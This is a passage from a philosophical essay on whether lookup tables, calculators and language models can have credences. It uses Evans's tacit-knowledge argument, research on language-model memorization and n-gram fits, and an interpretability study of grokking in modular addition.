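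The same goes for opinions. Suppose the forecaster learns her 27 rows by heart and forgets how she calculated them. When someone mentions falling pressure and dark cloud, she says "75%" at once. She still has a credence of 0.75, because she acts on the number. She will take her coat, advise a neighbour to bring in the washing and refuse a bet at bad odds. She will also begin to doubt the number after a long run of dry mornings with those signs.

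Someone else might memorize the same 27 answers as sounds in a language she doesn't speak, much as Block imagines an English speaker memorizing replies in Chinese. Her answers would be just as well calibrated, and we could learn nothing from them about how confident she was of rain. Both women retrieve stored answers, but only the forecaster can use hers, as the third version of the program uses the probability it looks up. The last version has stored the actions and discarded the probability.

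### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky asks how anyone would come to have a giant table that behaves like a person. He is writing about consciousness and arguing against the idea of a "zombie", a being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experiences. A table whose outputs describe an inner life looks like an example. Nearly all possible tables of that size produce nonsense, so one that matches a human being's behavior is an extraordinary coincidence unless something explains it.

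The obvious explanation is that someone computed the entries from a description of a human brain. Yudkowsky compares such a table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is on the other end of the line. A philosopher might insist that someone pulled the table out of a bin containing every possible table. Then its sensible answers come from whoever recognised the right table. If nobody recognised it and it was picked by pure luck, they come from the philosopher, who stipulated that the lucky table would be the one in the story. Yudkowsky thinks that a table that really came about by chance would not be conscious.

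Yudkowsky and McDermott begin with much the same compiled table, but Yudkowsky thinks its words come from a mind somewhere else, while McDermott thinks the table may itself be a mind in an odd form. Yudkowsky's description better fits the version of the rain machine without *p*, because its outputs are decisions that the forecaster's percentages had already settled.

His question is also useful for thinking about calibration. The chance of getting 10,000 true-or-false answers right by tossing coins is about 1 in 10^3010, so a table that gets them right must have its information from somewhere. But good probabilities don't always come from someone who was confident of them. The numbers in the bank's table came from counting old loans, which a program can do. By contrast, Yudkowsky mentions a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and points out that those people,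 at least, were conscious. Similarly, a program that repeated the percentages of good human forecasters would be calibrated because the forecasters were, and the credences would belong to them.

On the mentalist view, a table's origin makes no difference to whether it has credences, as with Block's accidental machine, but it does affect what we can learn from its answers. Someone who finds the forecaster's 27 rows after her death, and knows that she worked them out and relied on them, can tell how confident she was of rain on each kind of morning. If a random number generator had happened to print the same rows, the forecasts would be just as accurate, but they would not be a record of anyone's confidence.

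## Evans's two speakers: a list and a set of rules

The forecaster who memorized her 27 rows and the woman who learned them as foreign sounds give identical answers whenever someone asks for the probability of rain. Any difference between them is therefore internal, and a sceptic may fairly ask how anyone could find it. The British philosopher Gareth Evans took up a similar problem about language in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using an example small enough that one can count its parts.

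### A language of 100 sentences

Evans's language has ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". There are two ways to describe what the language's speakers understand, which Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, calls T1 and T2. T1 is a list of 100 statements, each giving the condition under which one sentence is true. T2 has 21 statements. Ten say whom the names refer to, ten say what the predicates are true of, and the last says that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the person it names. All 100 statements in T1 follow from T2, so the two descriptions agree about every sentence in the language.

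Suppose T1 describes how one speaker's understanding works and T2 describes another's. By a disposition, Evans meant an underlying state that causes a pattern of behaviour, not just the pattern. The first speaker has 100 of these states, one per sentence, like a tourist who has memorised a phrasebook. The second has 20, one per word. Her understanding of each sentence draws on two of them, and each plays a part in ten sentences.

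Philosophers call such states tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, people can rarely put this knowledge into words, and most or all of it is inaccessible to consciousness.

Both of Evans's speakers understand the language. Block's argument depends on readers agreeing that his machine is unintelligent, and some don't. Evans's example doesn't depend on this, because someone who thinks Block's machine has a mind can still accept that a speaker with 100 states differs from one with 20.

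### Learning, forgetting and correcting

Evans thought that a good enough account of the speakers' brains would settle which description fitted which speaker. Without one, he proposed looking at how people gain and lose their understanding of sentences. Someone who has learned "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" may understand "Harry is happy" the first time she hears it. One would expect this if she has a state for each word, but not if each sentence has its own state. If an illness makes her stop understanding "John is bald" and the other nine sentences about John, her understanding of all ten probably depended on one state.

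Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in the 1980s, added a third kind of evidence, how people revise what they understand. If the second speaker finds out that "bald" means freckled, she corrects her understanding of all ten sentences containing the word at once, while the first speaker has to correct each one separately.

Revisions to a speaker's understanding can also distinguish theories that losses of understanding cannot. In *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Tim Thornton describes a third theory, T3, which drops the general rule for combining names and predicates and writes it into each of the ten statements about predicates. A speaker who changed her mind about how names and predicates combine would need to make one correction if T2 described her and ten if T3 did.

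All three kinds of evidence can mislead. A program could learn the 20 words, write out the 100 meanings and then delete the words, much as McDermott's compiler turns a program into a table. It would have learned like the second speaker but would now work like the first.

Davies himself found the problem with using loss to tell the two speakers apart. He imagines a speaker who stores the whole list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, fed by two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to John's cells fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once, despite having only a list. Davies explains that the supply lines do not depend on the information in the cells, and he introduced revision to rule out such cases.

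Thornton asks why somebody couldn't invent a similar story about revision. In one such story, a clerk watches over the list, and whenever anyone corrects a sentence about John, she corrects the other nine to match. The system of clerk and list passes the test, but the clerk can do her job only if she has grasped how the ten sentences are connected. So the system contains a rule, which it uses to make corrections but not to give answers. An investigator could discover this by locking the clerk out of the room and changing one entry.

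### A common cause inside the system

Davies's own condition concerns what causes the answers. In a 1990 passage quoted in Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), he considers several input-output pairs that share a pattern and asks whether some component "operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If one does, he calls the process causally systematic relative to that pattern. The second speaker's state for "John" is such a factor in ten sentences. The first speaker instead has ten separate states, one for each sentence, that happen to fit the same pattern.

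Tacit knowledge of a whole theory requires more than one such factor. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, summarises Davies as requiring that the person have a separate internal element for each proposition of the theory, and that the causal relations among these elements match the logical relations among the propositions.

The condition suggests an experiment, which Budding describes, of changing one internal part of a system and seeing which answers change. If the part is a common factor, every answer of its kind should change. If the system has memorized its answers one by one, only one will. Answers of other kinds should stay the same, since otherwise the change might be general damage to the system, which also alters many answers together.

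### The rain forecaster's seven numbers

The forecaster calculated the 27 probabilities in her table from seven numbers. One is the prior, the 30% of days on which it rains. The other six are the likelihoods of each of the three signs on rainy days and on dry days. A calculator that stores only these seven numbers and applies Bayes' rule gives the same 27 answers. The table corresponds to Evans's first speaker and the calculator to his second.

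Suppose an engineer changes one number at a time in the calculator and the table. In the calculator, she first raises the prior from 0.3 to 0.5. With all three signs present, the odds of rain were 6 to 1 and are now 1 × 2 × 3.5 × 2 = 14 to 1, a probability of 14/15, or about 0.93. She then returns the prior to 0.3 and lowers the likelihood of falling pressure on rainy days from 80% to 60%. In the table, she changes the entry for falling pressure and dark cloud from 0.75 to 0.20.

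| Signs | Original answer | Prior 0.5 | Pressure likelihood 60% | One table entry changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none checked | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| falling pressure only | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| falling pressure, dark cloud | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| dark cloud, south wind | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| all three present | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| all three absent | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

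A change to the prior alters all 27 answers. A change to the likelihood alters only the 18 for which somebody has checked the pressure, and a change to a table entry alters one.

Evans's evidence from learning also has a counterpart here. Someone who knows the rule needs only seven forecasts to work out the rest: the one for no signs and six for a single sign, present or absent. Falling pressure alone doubles the odds and dark cloud alone multiplies them by 3.5, so the two together must multiply them by seven. Someone learning the list has to be told the other 20 forecasts as well.

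A device can also be part rule and part list. Suppose the engineer leaves the table as it is but adds a dial to the display that multiplies the odds from the table. With the dial at 7/3, the device gives exactly the answers of a calculator with a prior of 0.5. The dial is a common cause of all 27 answers, but the table entries that depend on the pressure still have no common cause. We therefore have to ask whether a particular family of answers has a common cause, rather than whether the system as a whole has one.

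### The condition on credence

The comparison motivates the condition that one internal state must account for a family of related answers for the system to have a credence, so that changing the state changes all of the answers together. Philosophers who think of credences as inner causes have good reason to accept some version of this condition. If the forecaster is 75% confident of rain, that one fact about her should explain why she says "75%", why she says "25%" when asked about a dry day, and why she takes her coat.

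However, this family differs from the one in the table above. It consists of everything that depends on her confidence on a single morning, while the calculator's prior connects her answers across mornings with different evidence. The forecaster who has memorized her rows and forgotten the calculation is a list in Evans's sense, yet it seemed right to say that she is 75% confident of rain. She meets the condition for the single-morning family but not for the one that connects different mornings, so having a credence does not require a rule like the calculator's.

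Such a rule would still better explain why her answers are right. Twenty-seven separate entries could all be accurate only if each had its own connection to the weather, or if someone had worked them out together.

### Wright's objections

Crispin Wright doesn't dispute that the evidence from learning and loss would be significant, but his main objection is that it gives no reason to prefer T2. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add causal hypotheses, such as that a single brain state plays a part in every sentence containing "John". The expanded list would describe the speaker just as well, without specifying that the state is about John. Thornton reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory counts as a theory of meaning, whatever it states, as long as its success depends on its getting the meanings right.

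The same complaint applies to the calculator. An engineer might list its 27 answers, add that one stored number affects all of them, and see no need to call that number the probability of rain. But this description doesn't explain how to adjust the number for a new place. If the calculator moves to a town where it rains on half the days and the signs behave as before, its owner should set the number to 0.5. Someone who knows that the number represents how often it rains will know to do this, while someone who knows only that it affects every answer won't know whether to raise or lower it. So there is a case for saying that the number carries information about rain, though much more would be needed to show that the calculator is confident of anything.

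Wright also notices that Evans counts 20 states although T2 has 21 statements, because Evans leaves out the rule of combination. Evans defines tacit knowledge of a name as a disposition to judge correctly any sentence that joins it to a predicate the speaker knows, so anyone with the 20 dispositions can already put the words together, and the rule adds no further ability. Davies's version handles the rule better, because it requires an element that corresponds to it. The calculator has such an element. An engineer could leave its seven numbers alone but make it use only the strongest sign instead of multiplying them all. The seven forecasts that rest on one sign or none would stay the same, and the other 20 would change.

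A further objection is that Evans's definitions are circular. He defines knowing a name by what the speaker does with the predicates she knows, and knowing a predicate by what she does with the names she knows. Wright grants that we ordinarily think about understanding a word this way, but he wants more from the definition of a disposition. Defining credence raises the same difficulty. Being confident of rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if she minds getting wet, and minding getting wet leads her to take one only if she thinks rain is likely enough. A mentalist who defines these two states by what they jointly cause must either accept the circle or define both at once.

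Wright proposes treating a theory of meaning like a theory of how pigeons find their way home. Researchers first work out what program could turn the information available to a pigeon into a direction of flight, and biologists then find out how real pigeons embody it. He sees no reason why each statement of the theory should match exactly one state of the brain. If he is right, the common cause of a family of answers may be spread over many parts of a system, and an experimenter who applies the test to a trained network by changing one part at a time could miss it.

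### What the calculator lacks

A cheap calculator can store seven numbers and multiply them. It meets the condition for all 27 answers, but hardly anyone would say it has opinions about the weather.

Evans denied that the tacit knowledge behind our understanding of words is belief. He contrasts a person with a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. The rat's "belief" that the food is poisonous only makes it avoid the food. A person with the same belief may keep the food from her family, or feed it to them. She may take a little each day to build up resistance, or just enough to make herself too ill to keep an unwelcome promise. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. Tacit knowledge of language is more like the rat's state, since we use it only to speak and understand. In a passage that Thornton quotes, Evans denies that what a speaker tacitly knows is "even potentially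 at the service of any other project".

John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge has few uses, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that the number of uses doesn't matter, because someone who knows the plot will act on it differently as her other beliefs and desires change. She might reveal the ending to annoy a friend, or keep quiet to please him. The calculator's seven numbers have only one use, whatever else is true of the calculator.

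A common cause need not resemble a stored statement. Heal imagines someone who carries around a spare heart and experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a group of predictions, and a change in one of them, after an illness for instance, would alter its group and leave the others unchanged. The heart certainly has no beliefs about hearts, yet by Davies's standard it embodies a theory of them for its owner. Heal finds this result unfortunate, because it threatens to erase the difference between having a theory of a thing and having a working copy of it.

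The rain program that stores a probability *p* and uses it for both tickets and umbrellas goes a little further than the calculator. It also stores the umbrella threshold, so when the forecaster buys her expensive suit, someone only has to lower that number for the robot arm to take the umbrella on a morning when *p* is 0.24. The program then acts differently on the same probability because something that stands in for a desire has changed. Evans found this kind of flexibility in people and not in rats, but the program has it for two decisions, while a person has it for indefinitely many.

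## Language models tested for being lookup tables

The forecaster knows whether her rain machine is a table or a calculator, because she chose how to build it. Training, rather than a person, determines whether a language model uses stored continuations, a set of rules or a mixture.

A language model can't be a lookup table with an entry for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20 possible contexts of 20 tokens, or about 10^94, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Storing one next token for every two-token context would take about 5 gigabytes, which a large model could hold, but doing the same for three-token contexts would take about 240 terabytes, far more than any model contains.

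Sceptics therefore have a smaller table in mind, made from the training text. In a 2021 paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) distinguishes two readings of this description. It may describe only the model's task, which is to combine tokens according to the statistics of a large body of text, or it may claim that the model's method is to draw its output at random from a table it learned in training. Only the claim about method competes with credences as an explanation of calibration, and researchers can test it.

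### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can beat chance on one only by storing something about it. They measured memorization as the total information in the data minus the information still needed to reconstruct it given the model's predictions. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable value in the network). A network with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences.

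Morris and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits from the same kind of test on another family of networks.

By any of these estimates, a model is far too small to store its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. That is roughly one bit per page, while a page of English carries something like 2,000 bits.

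Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with duplicates removed. Models trained on small datasets memorized individual passages. Once the data outgrew a model's capacity, its predictions on unseen text began to improve quickly. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information among them. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from the predictability of the text.

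This result concerns passages that each occur once, but ordinary training data repeat many things. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and Cooper and colleagues got a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by typing its first few words.

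Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that Pythia, a family of open models, can reproduce word for word. Most occur more than five times in the training data, like Bible verses and software licences. Some follow a pattern that a model could continue without having seen the passage, like a list of numbers that go up by one. The rest, which are rare and have no such pattern, made up 4.49% of the memorized passages in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest, so larger models store more of these rare passages.

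Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that Pythia memorized much of the text it could later recite very early in training, before or while it learned basic grammar. Morris and colleagues found that models generalized only after filling their capacity to memorize. Both findings can be right, because Eichin and colleagues followed passages that the finished model could recite, half of which are repeated more than five times in the training data. They also found that, on their own computers, the model did not reproduce 10–20% of the passages on the published list of memorized text word for word, probably because of tiny differences in the arithmetic, whereas a lookup table would return the same text on any computer.

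A language model therefore contains something like a table for parts of Harry Potter, but it can't contain one for most of what people ask it. Like the rain table with a dial on the display, it can combine a list with a rule, so one has to ask which of the two produces a given answer.

### Counting short runs of words

A table could cover much more text if it stored short runs of tokens instead of passages. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram table lists how often each token has followed each run in some body of text. If "play" follows 300 of the 1,000 occurrences of "loved to", the table gives "play" a probability of 30% after "loved to". Like the bank's table of old loans, it is roughly calibrated for new text of the same kind if each count is large enough.

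In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a network with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and compared its best guess for each next token with the guesses of many rules based on n-gram counts. Some rules skip tokens in the context, and others let any token fill a certain place. For example, in an unseen story containing the words "Roxy loved to climb", the model's best guess after "loved to" was "play". A rule that counts what follows a full stop, any one word and "loved to" gave the same guess.

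The table gives the share of tokens in unseen stories on which a rule's best guess matched the model's. The fixed rule always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data.

| Longest context | Best-fitting rule for each token | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30% | 30% |
| 3 tokens | 54% | 49% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 55% |
| 7 tokens | 78% | 57% |

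With another measure of fit, the best result rises to 79%, and on Wikipedia it is 68%. These figures are weak evidence that most of the model is a table of short runs, because Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule separately for each token, from as many as 378, after seeing what the model predicted. With so many rules, one will often agree with the model. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations, since nothing determines in advance which rule will fit. The fixed rule, which can be applied without seeing the model's predictions, matches the model only 57% of the time.

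Any good predictor of text should agree to some extent with counts of which words follow which. A person who knows English well would put "time" after "once upon a", and that is also the word that most often follows the phrase.

Language models most resemble lookup tables when they are small or early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that a small model's probabilities first followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, and so on up to runs of at least five. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia models with counts of five-token runs on Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion, which is still small by current standards.

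Many longer runs of tokens never occur even in a very large corpus, so a table has no counts for them. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for the runs of tokens in ordinary questions. In one set of questions, 21% of the four-token runs and 44% of the five-token runs never occur in the corpus. Even an unremarkable run such as "asked king to send him" is missing. A table can fall back on shorter runs, but it then ignores much of what distinguishes one question from another.

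### Why good prediction is compression

A model with too little room for its training text can still predict that text well if it finds regularities in it. Information theory makes this precise. Suppose the forecaster wants to send a friend a record of which days were rainy, using as few bits as possible, and the friend already has her forecasts. The best code spends −log₂ p bits on an event to which the forecasts gave probability p. If the forecast is 30% every day, a rainy day costs 1.74 bits and a dry day 0.51, or 0.88 on average. Someone who forecasts 50% on half the days and 10% on the others, and is right about the frequencies, needs only 0.73 bits per day. Over 1,000 days her better forecasts save about 147 bits. (A code can come as close as one likes to these fractions of a bit by encoding many days together.)

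The same formula applies to tokens. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) points out that the length of the best code for a text is the quantity that engineers minimise when they train a language model, so training a network to predict text also trains it to compress text.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

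Chinchilla compresses new material well, even pictures and sound, which are very unlike its training text. Remembered sentences would not help with these, so the model must have learned more general ways of exploiting patterns. If it had compressed only its own training text, that would tell us little, because memorization could explain the result. Someone who already owns a book can likewise receive a "copy" of it in a few bits, since the sender only has to name the title.

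### Questions whose answers nobody put in

Yetman's main argument starts from the premise that tables "only give back what has been already put in", a phrase he borrows from the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. He concludes that a model that does well on questions unlike any in its training text must be doing more than looking answers up. His evidence includes an experiment with a small network that plays the board game Othello and another about colours.

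Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-3 on colour names and their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so that red is (255, 0, 0). Web pages often list these codes beside the names, and the model could have memorized the lists. Patel and Pavlick therefore treated 367 colours as points in a three-dimensional space and rotated them all together by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A rotation mismatches the names and their real codes but keeps the distances between colours the same, so navy blue is still close to blue. For comparison, they also assigned the names to the points at random. Their analogy for the rotation is a person lost in the woods. If you point east and tell her it is north, she will conclude that west is south, because she knows how the directions relate to one another.

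Each prompt listed the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the space, such as shades of red, each with its code. GPT-3 then had to name a colour from a different region, given only its code. In a similar test, the prompt had small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a compass direction. The labels covered some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. The table gives the share of cases in which one of the model's three most probable answers was right.

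| Test | Ordinary | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-3, compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, colours | 19% | 18% | 16% |

If GPT-3 had relied on memorized lists, the rotation should have ruined its answers. GPT-2's small drop in the random condition suggests that the smaller model had learned little from the examples.

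The colour result is weaker than it looks, though, because Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the right name, so "blue" counted for "navy blue", and every prompt included blue among its examples. A device that copied the name of the nearest example would have scored some points, and rotating the colours would not have lowered its score. (Yetman thinks the marking was too strict, because he takes it to have required the exact name. Patel and Pavlick also marked the answers that way, and report lower scores with the same trend.) Copying is a poor explanation of the compass result, because the examples did not contain the words "south" or "west".

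Researchers have since run harder tests on models newer than GPT-3. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o and the open model OLMo. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts contained no example sentences. The correct answers were therefore unlikely as ordinary text, so a model that always chose the most familiar continuation would have got them wrong. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most of the models. Some of the translations matched the answer key exactly.

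The models varied widely, and familiar wording still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when statistical patterns favor a different response, not that they understand it as people do. None of the models they tested is among the strongest of 2026, so the failures may be weak evidence about current ones.

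New mathematical proofs are a clearer test of whether a language model is a lookup table. When a model proves a conjecture that has been open for decades, and a proof-checking program confirms every step, nobody can have put the proof into a table beforehand, because nobody had one. The individual steps may be familiar, but the model still had to find an order in which they lead to the result.

### Looser kinds of table

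A sceptic can respond by giving up exact matching. Yetman discusses two such proposals. Walid Saba compares language models to "fuzzy hash tables", and Subbarao Kambhampati describes what they do as "approximate retrieval". A fuzzy table sorts inputs into buckets by the features they share and gives everything in a bucket a similar output. Yetman's example is an English-to-French translation program that sorts words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has learned that "cat" is *chat* and "kitten" is *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it answers *chaton*, because the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* match "kitten" best.

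Yetman replies that the buckets are stored representations of features of the input, so the proposal describes one way a system could use representations, not an alternative to them. This is right, but it matters a lot which features define the buckets. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same words but describe different events. A model that retrieved answers by surface features like shared words should fail wherever similar wording calls for different answers, and Zimmerman and colleagues designed their tasks so that familiar patterns would often lead to wrong answers. If the features can be as abstract as the meaning of a sentence, approximate retrieval is compatible with any amount of success, and it is no longer clear what the sceptic is denying.

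Unlike the rain table, a fuzzy table might have a single state behind many acts. It could put every morning with a 75% chance of rain in one bucket, and that bucket would determine the forecast, the price the robot arm pays and whether the arm picks up the umbrella. The mentalist's best reason for denying that the rain machine has credences would then not apply to the fuzzy table.

In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding detail from an image, and the computer fills the gaps with plausible guesses when it displays the picture. Chiang argued that a language model rephrases what it has read because it has lost the exact words, and that readers mistake the rephrasing for understanding.

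Yetman accepts that language models compress text, but argues that compression may be how they form representations. Whether compression loses detail depends on what is compressed. A list of all sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes up more than a megabyte. A blurry copy of the list might give 417 + 825 as "about 1,200", while the rule for addition takes only a few lines and gives exactly 1,242. The birthdays of minor politicians follow no such rule, so a model that hasn't stored them can only fill in a plausible date. Chiang's comparison of language models to blurry copies therefore fits the birthdays much better than the sums.

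Another fallback is the claim that models only interpolate, which means that they estimate an answer from known answers on either side of it. For example, a tide table that lists the water's height at two o'clock and three o'clock can be used to estimate the height at half past two, because the water rises smoothly. But there is no obvious halfway point between two questions about history. To interpolate between them, a system first has to arrange questions so that those with similar answers lie close together, and this is most of the difficulty. If a language model does this, the claim that it only interpolates is true but omits the arrangement that makes its answers good.

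### If it isn't a table

None of these fallbacks restores the kind of table that made Block's machine look stupid, and a language model isn't such a table for most of what people ask it. This removes a reason for denying that it has credences, but it doesn't show that it has them. Ruling out a table makes credences more likely, but it also makes other explanations of the model's good probabilities more likely, and it doesn't favour any of them. The calculator with seven percentages and the forecaster's notebook, for example, aren't tables, but they don't seem to have opinions about the weather.

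Yetman himself warns against inferring too much from flexible behaviour. He imagines a woman called Maha who drives from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken. She may have a mental map, or she may have tried every road until she found the school, or turned right at every corner out of habit in a town where that happens to work. We can't tell which from her arrival alone.

He also describes a real case, the language model BERT, which researchers had tested on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did well on the standard questions, but in 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that it relied partly on a shortcut, judging that one sentence follows from another if the first uses only words from the second. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". Unlike a lookup table, the shortcut applies to sentences nobody has ever written and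 takes almost no room to store, and it is often right. But it depends only on which words occur, so someone could use it without knowing anything about cats, dogs or chasing.

A language model's probabilities may likewise come from rules about text. Suppose that 15% of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that predicts text perfectly should give "Sydney" a probability of 15% there, and it will be well calibrated about what people write. That probability shouldn't be read as 15% confidence that Sydney is the capital, and a model could give it even if it had no credence about capitals.

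Rules about text can still carry information about other things, since people mostly write "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point with Patel and Pavlick's experiment, in which similarities among colour words in a model match similarities among the colours, such as closeness in wavelength. A model might therefore have a fairly rich representation of colour without having seen any. Yetman takes no side on whether models represent only text or the world too, or on whether any of their representations are beliefs. How well a model predicts unseen text can't settle either question, because a rule about what people write and a credence about Australia would both lead it to rank "Canberra" first.

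## Small networks whose internal method is known

Researchers can measure how well a full-size language model predicts, but they can seldom say how it reached a particular answer. They know much more about some small networks trained on artificial tasks whose rules are known exactly. In two of the cases below, the task is so small that a table of every right answer would fit on a phone. Such a table would give the same answers as a rule to every question, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

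### Adding on a dial

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 30 is 17, because the count starts again after 112. A table of the answers to all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums takes about 11 kilobytes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the rule, by contrast, is a single operation that every sum shares.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the sums of two numbers modulo 113, about 3,800 sums, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table of the training sums would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

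The trained network adds two numbers by representing each as an angle, which increases by a fixed step each time the number goes up by one. It uses standard trigonometric formulas to compute the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that sum and the answer's own angle. The cosine is 1 when the two angles point in the same direction and less otherwise, so the right answer scores highest.

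On a single dial, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore combines five dials. Each has 113 marks, and counting up by one turns their pointers by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively. On the 14-mark dial, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 marks is nearly a full turn. On the 35-mark dial, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is off by eight gets about 1.4.

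Nanda and colleagues found this method with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves. They expected a memorized list to be spread over many frequencies, but the network's stored numbers used only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts used only five of those. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single frequency.

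A formula can fit a network's activity without being its method, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so they had been contributing only noise. When the researchers blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies to the output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

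Nanda and colleagues used the same tool to find when the method formed. At many points in training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training sums. During the first 1,400 passes, this raised the error only slightly, since the network was answering from memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it raised the error more and more, although the intact network's error stayed flat on both training and unseen sums. The network was switching from a table to a rule on sums that it already got right. It lost the memorized answers only after that, and its accuracy on unseen sums then jumped.

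The network scored perfectly on its training sums at both 1,400 and 14,000 passes, but it used a different method at each point, so testing it only on those sums would not have revealed the change. Even its answers to unseen sums were misleading for a while, because they suggested that it was only a lookup table when a rule was already forming inside it.

The network lost its memorized answers because of weight decay, a training procedure that keeps shrinking a network's adjustable values, so that only those that reduce the error stay large. Memorizing requires more large values for each extra sum, while the rule requires the same number however many sums there are. With enough training data, the rule therefore requires fewer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Varma and colleagues tested this explanation. They used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that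 has learned the rule goes back to memorizing if its training continues on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned the rule without weight decay or a similar penalty.

Working out the method took a lot of manual effort, and the measurements apply only to this task. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that other researchers have found networks that do modular addition by a different mechanism, so finding that a network follows some rule does not tell us which one. Modular addition also involves no uncertainty. Each angle affects every sum that contains its number, as each word state did for Evans's second speaker, but nothing in the network resembles being 75% sure.

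### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can depend on discs several squares away, which may have changed colour many times.

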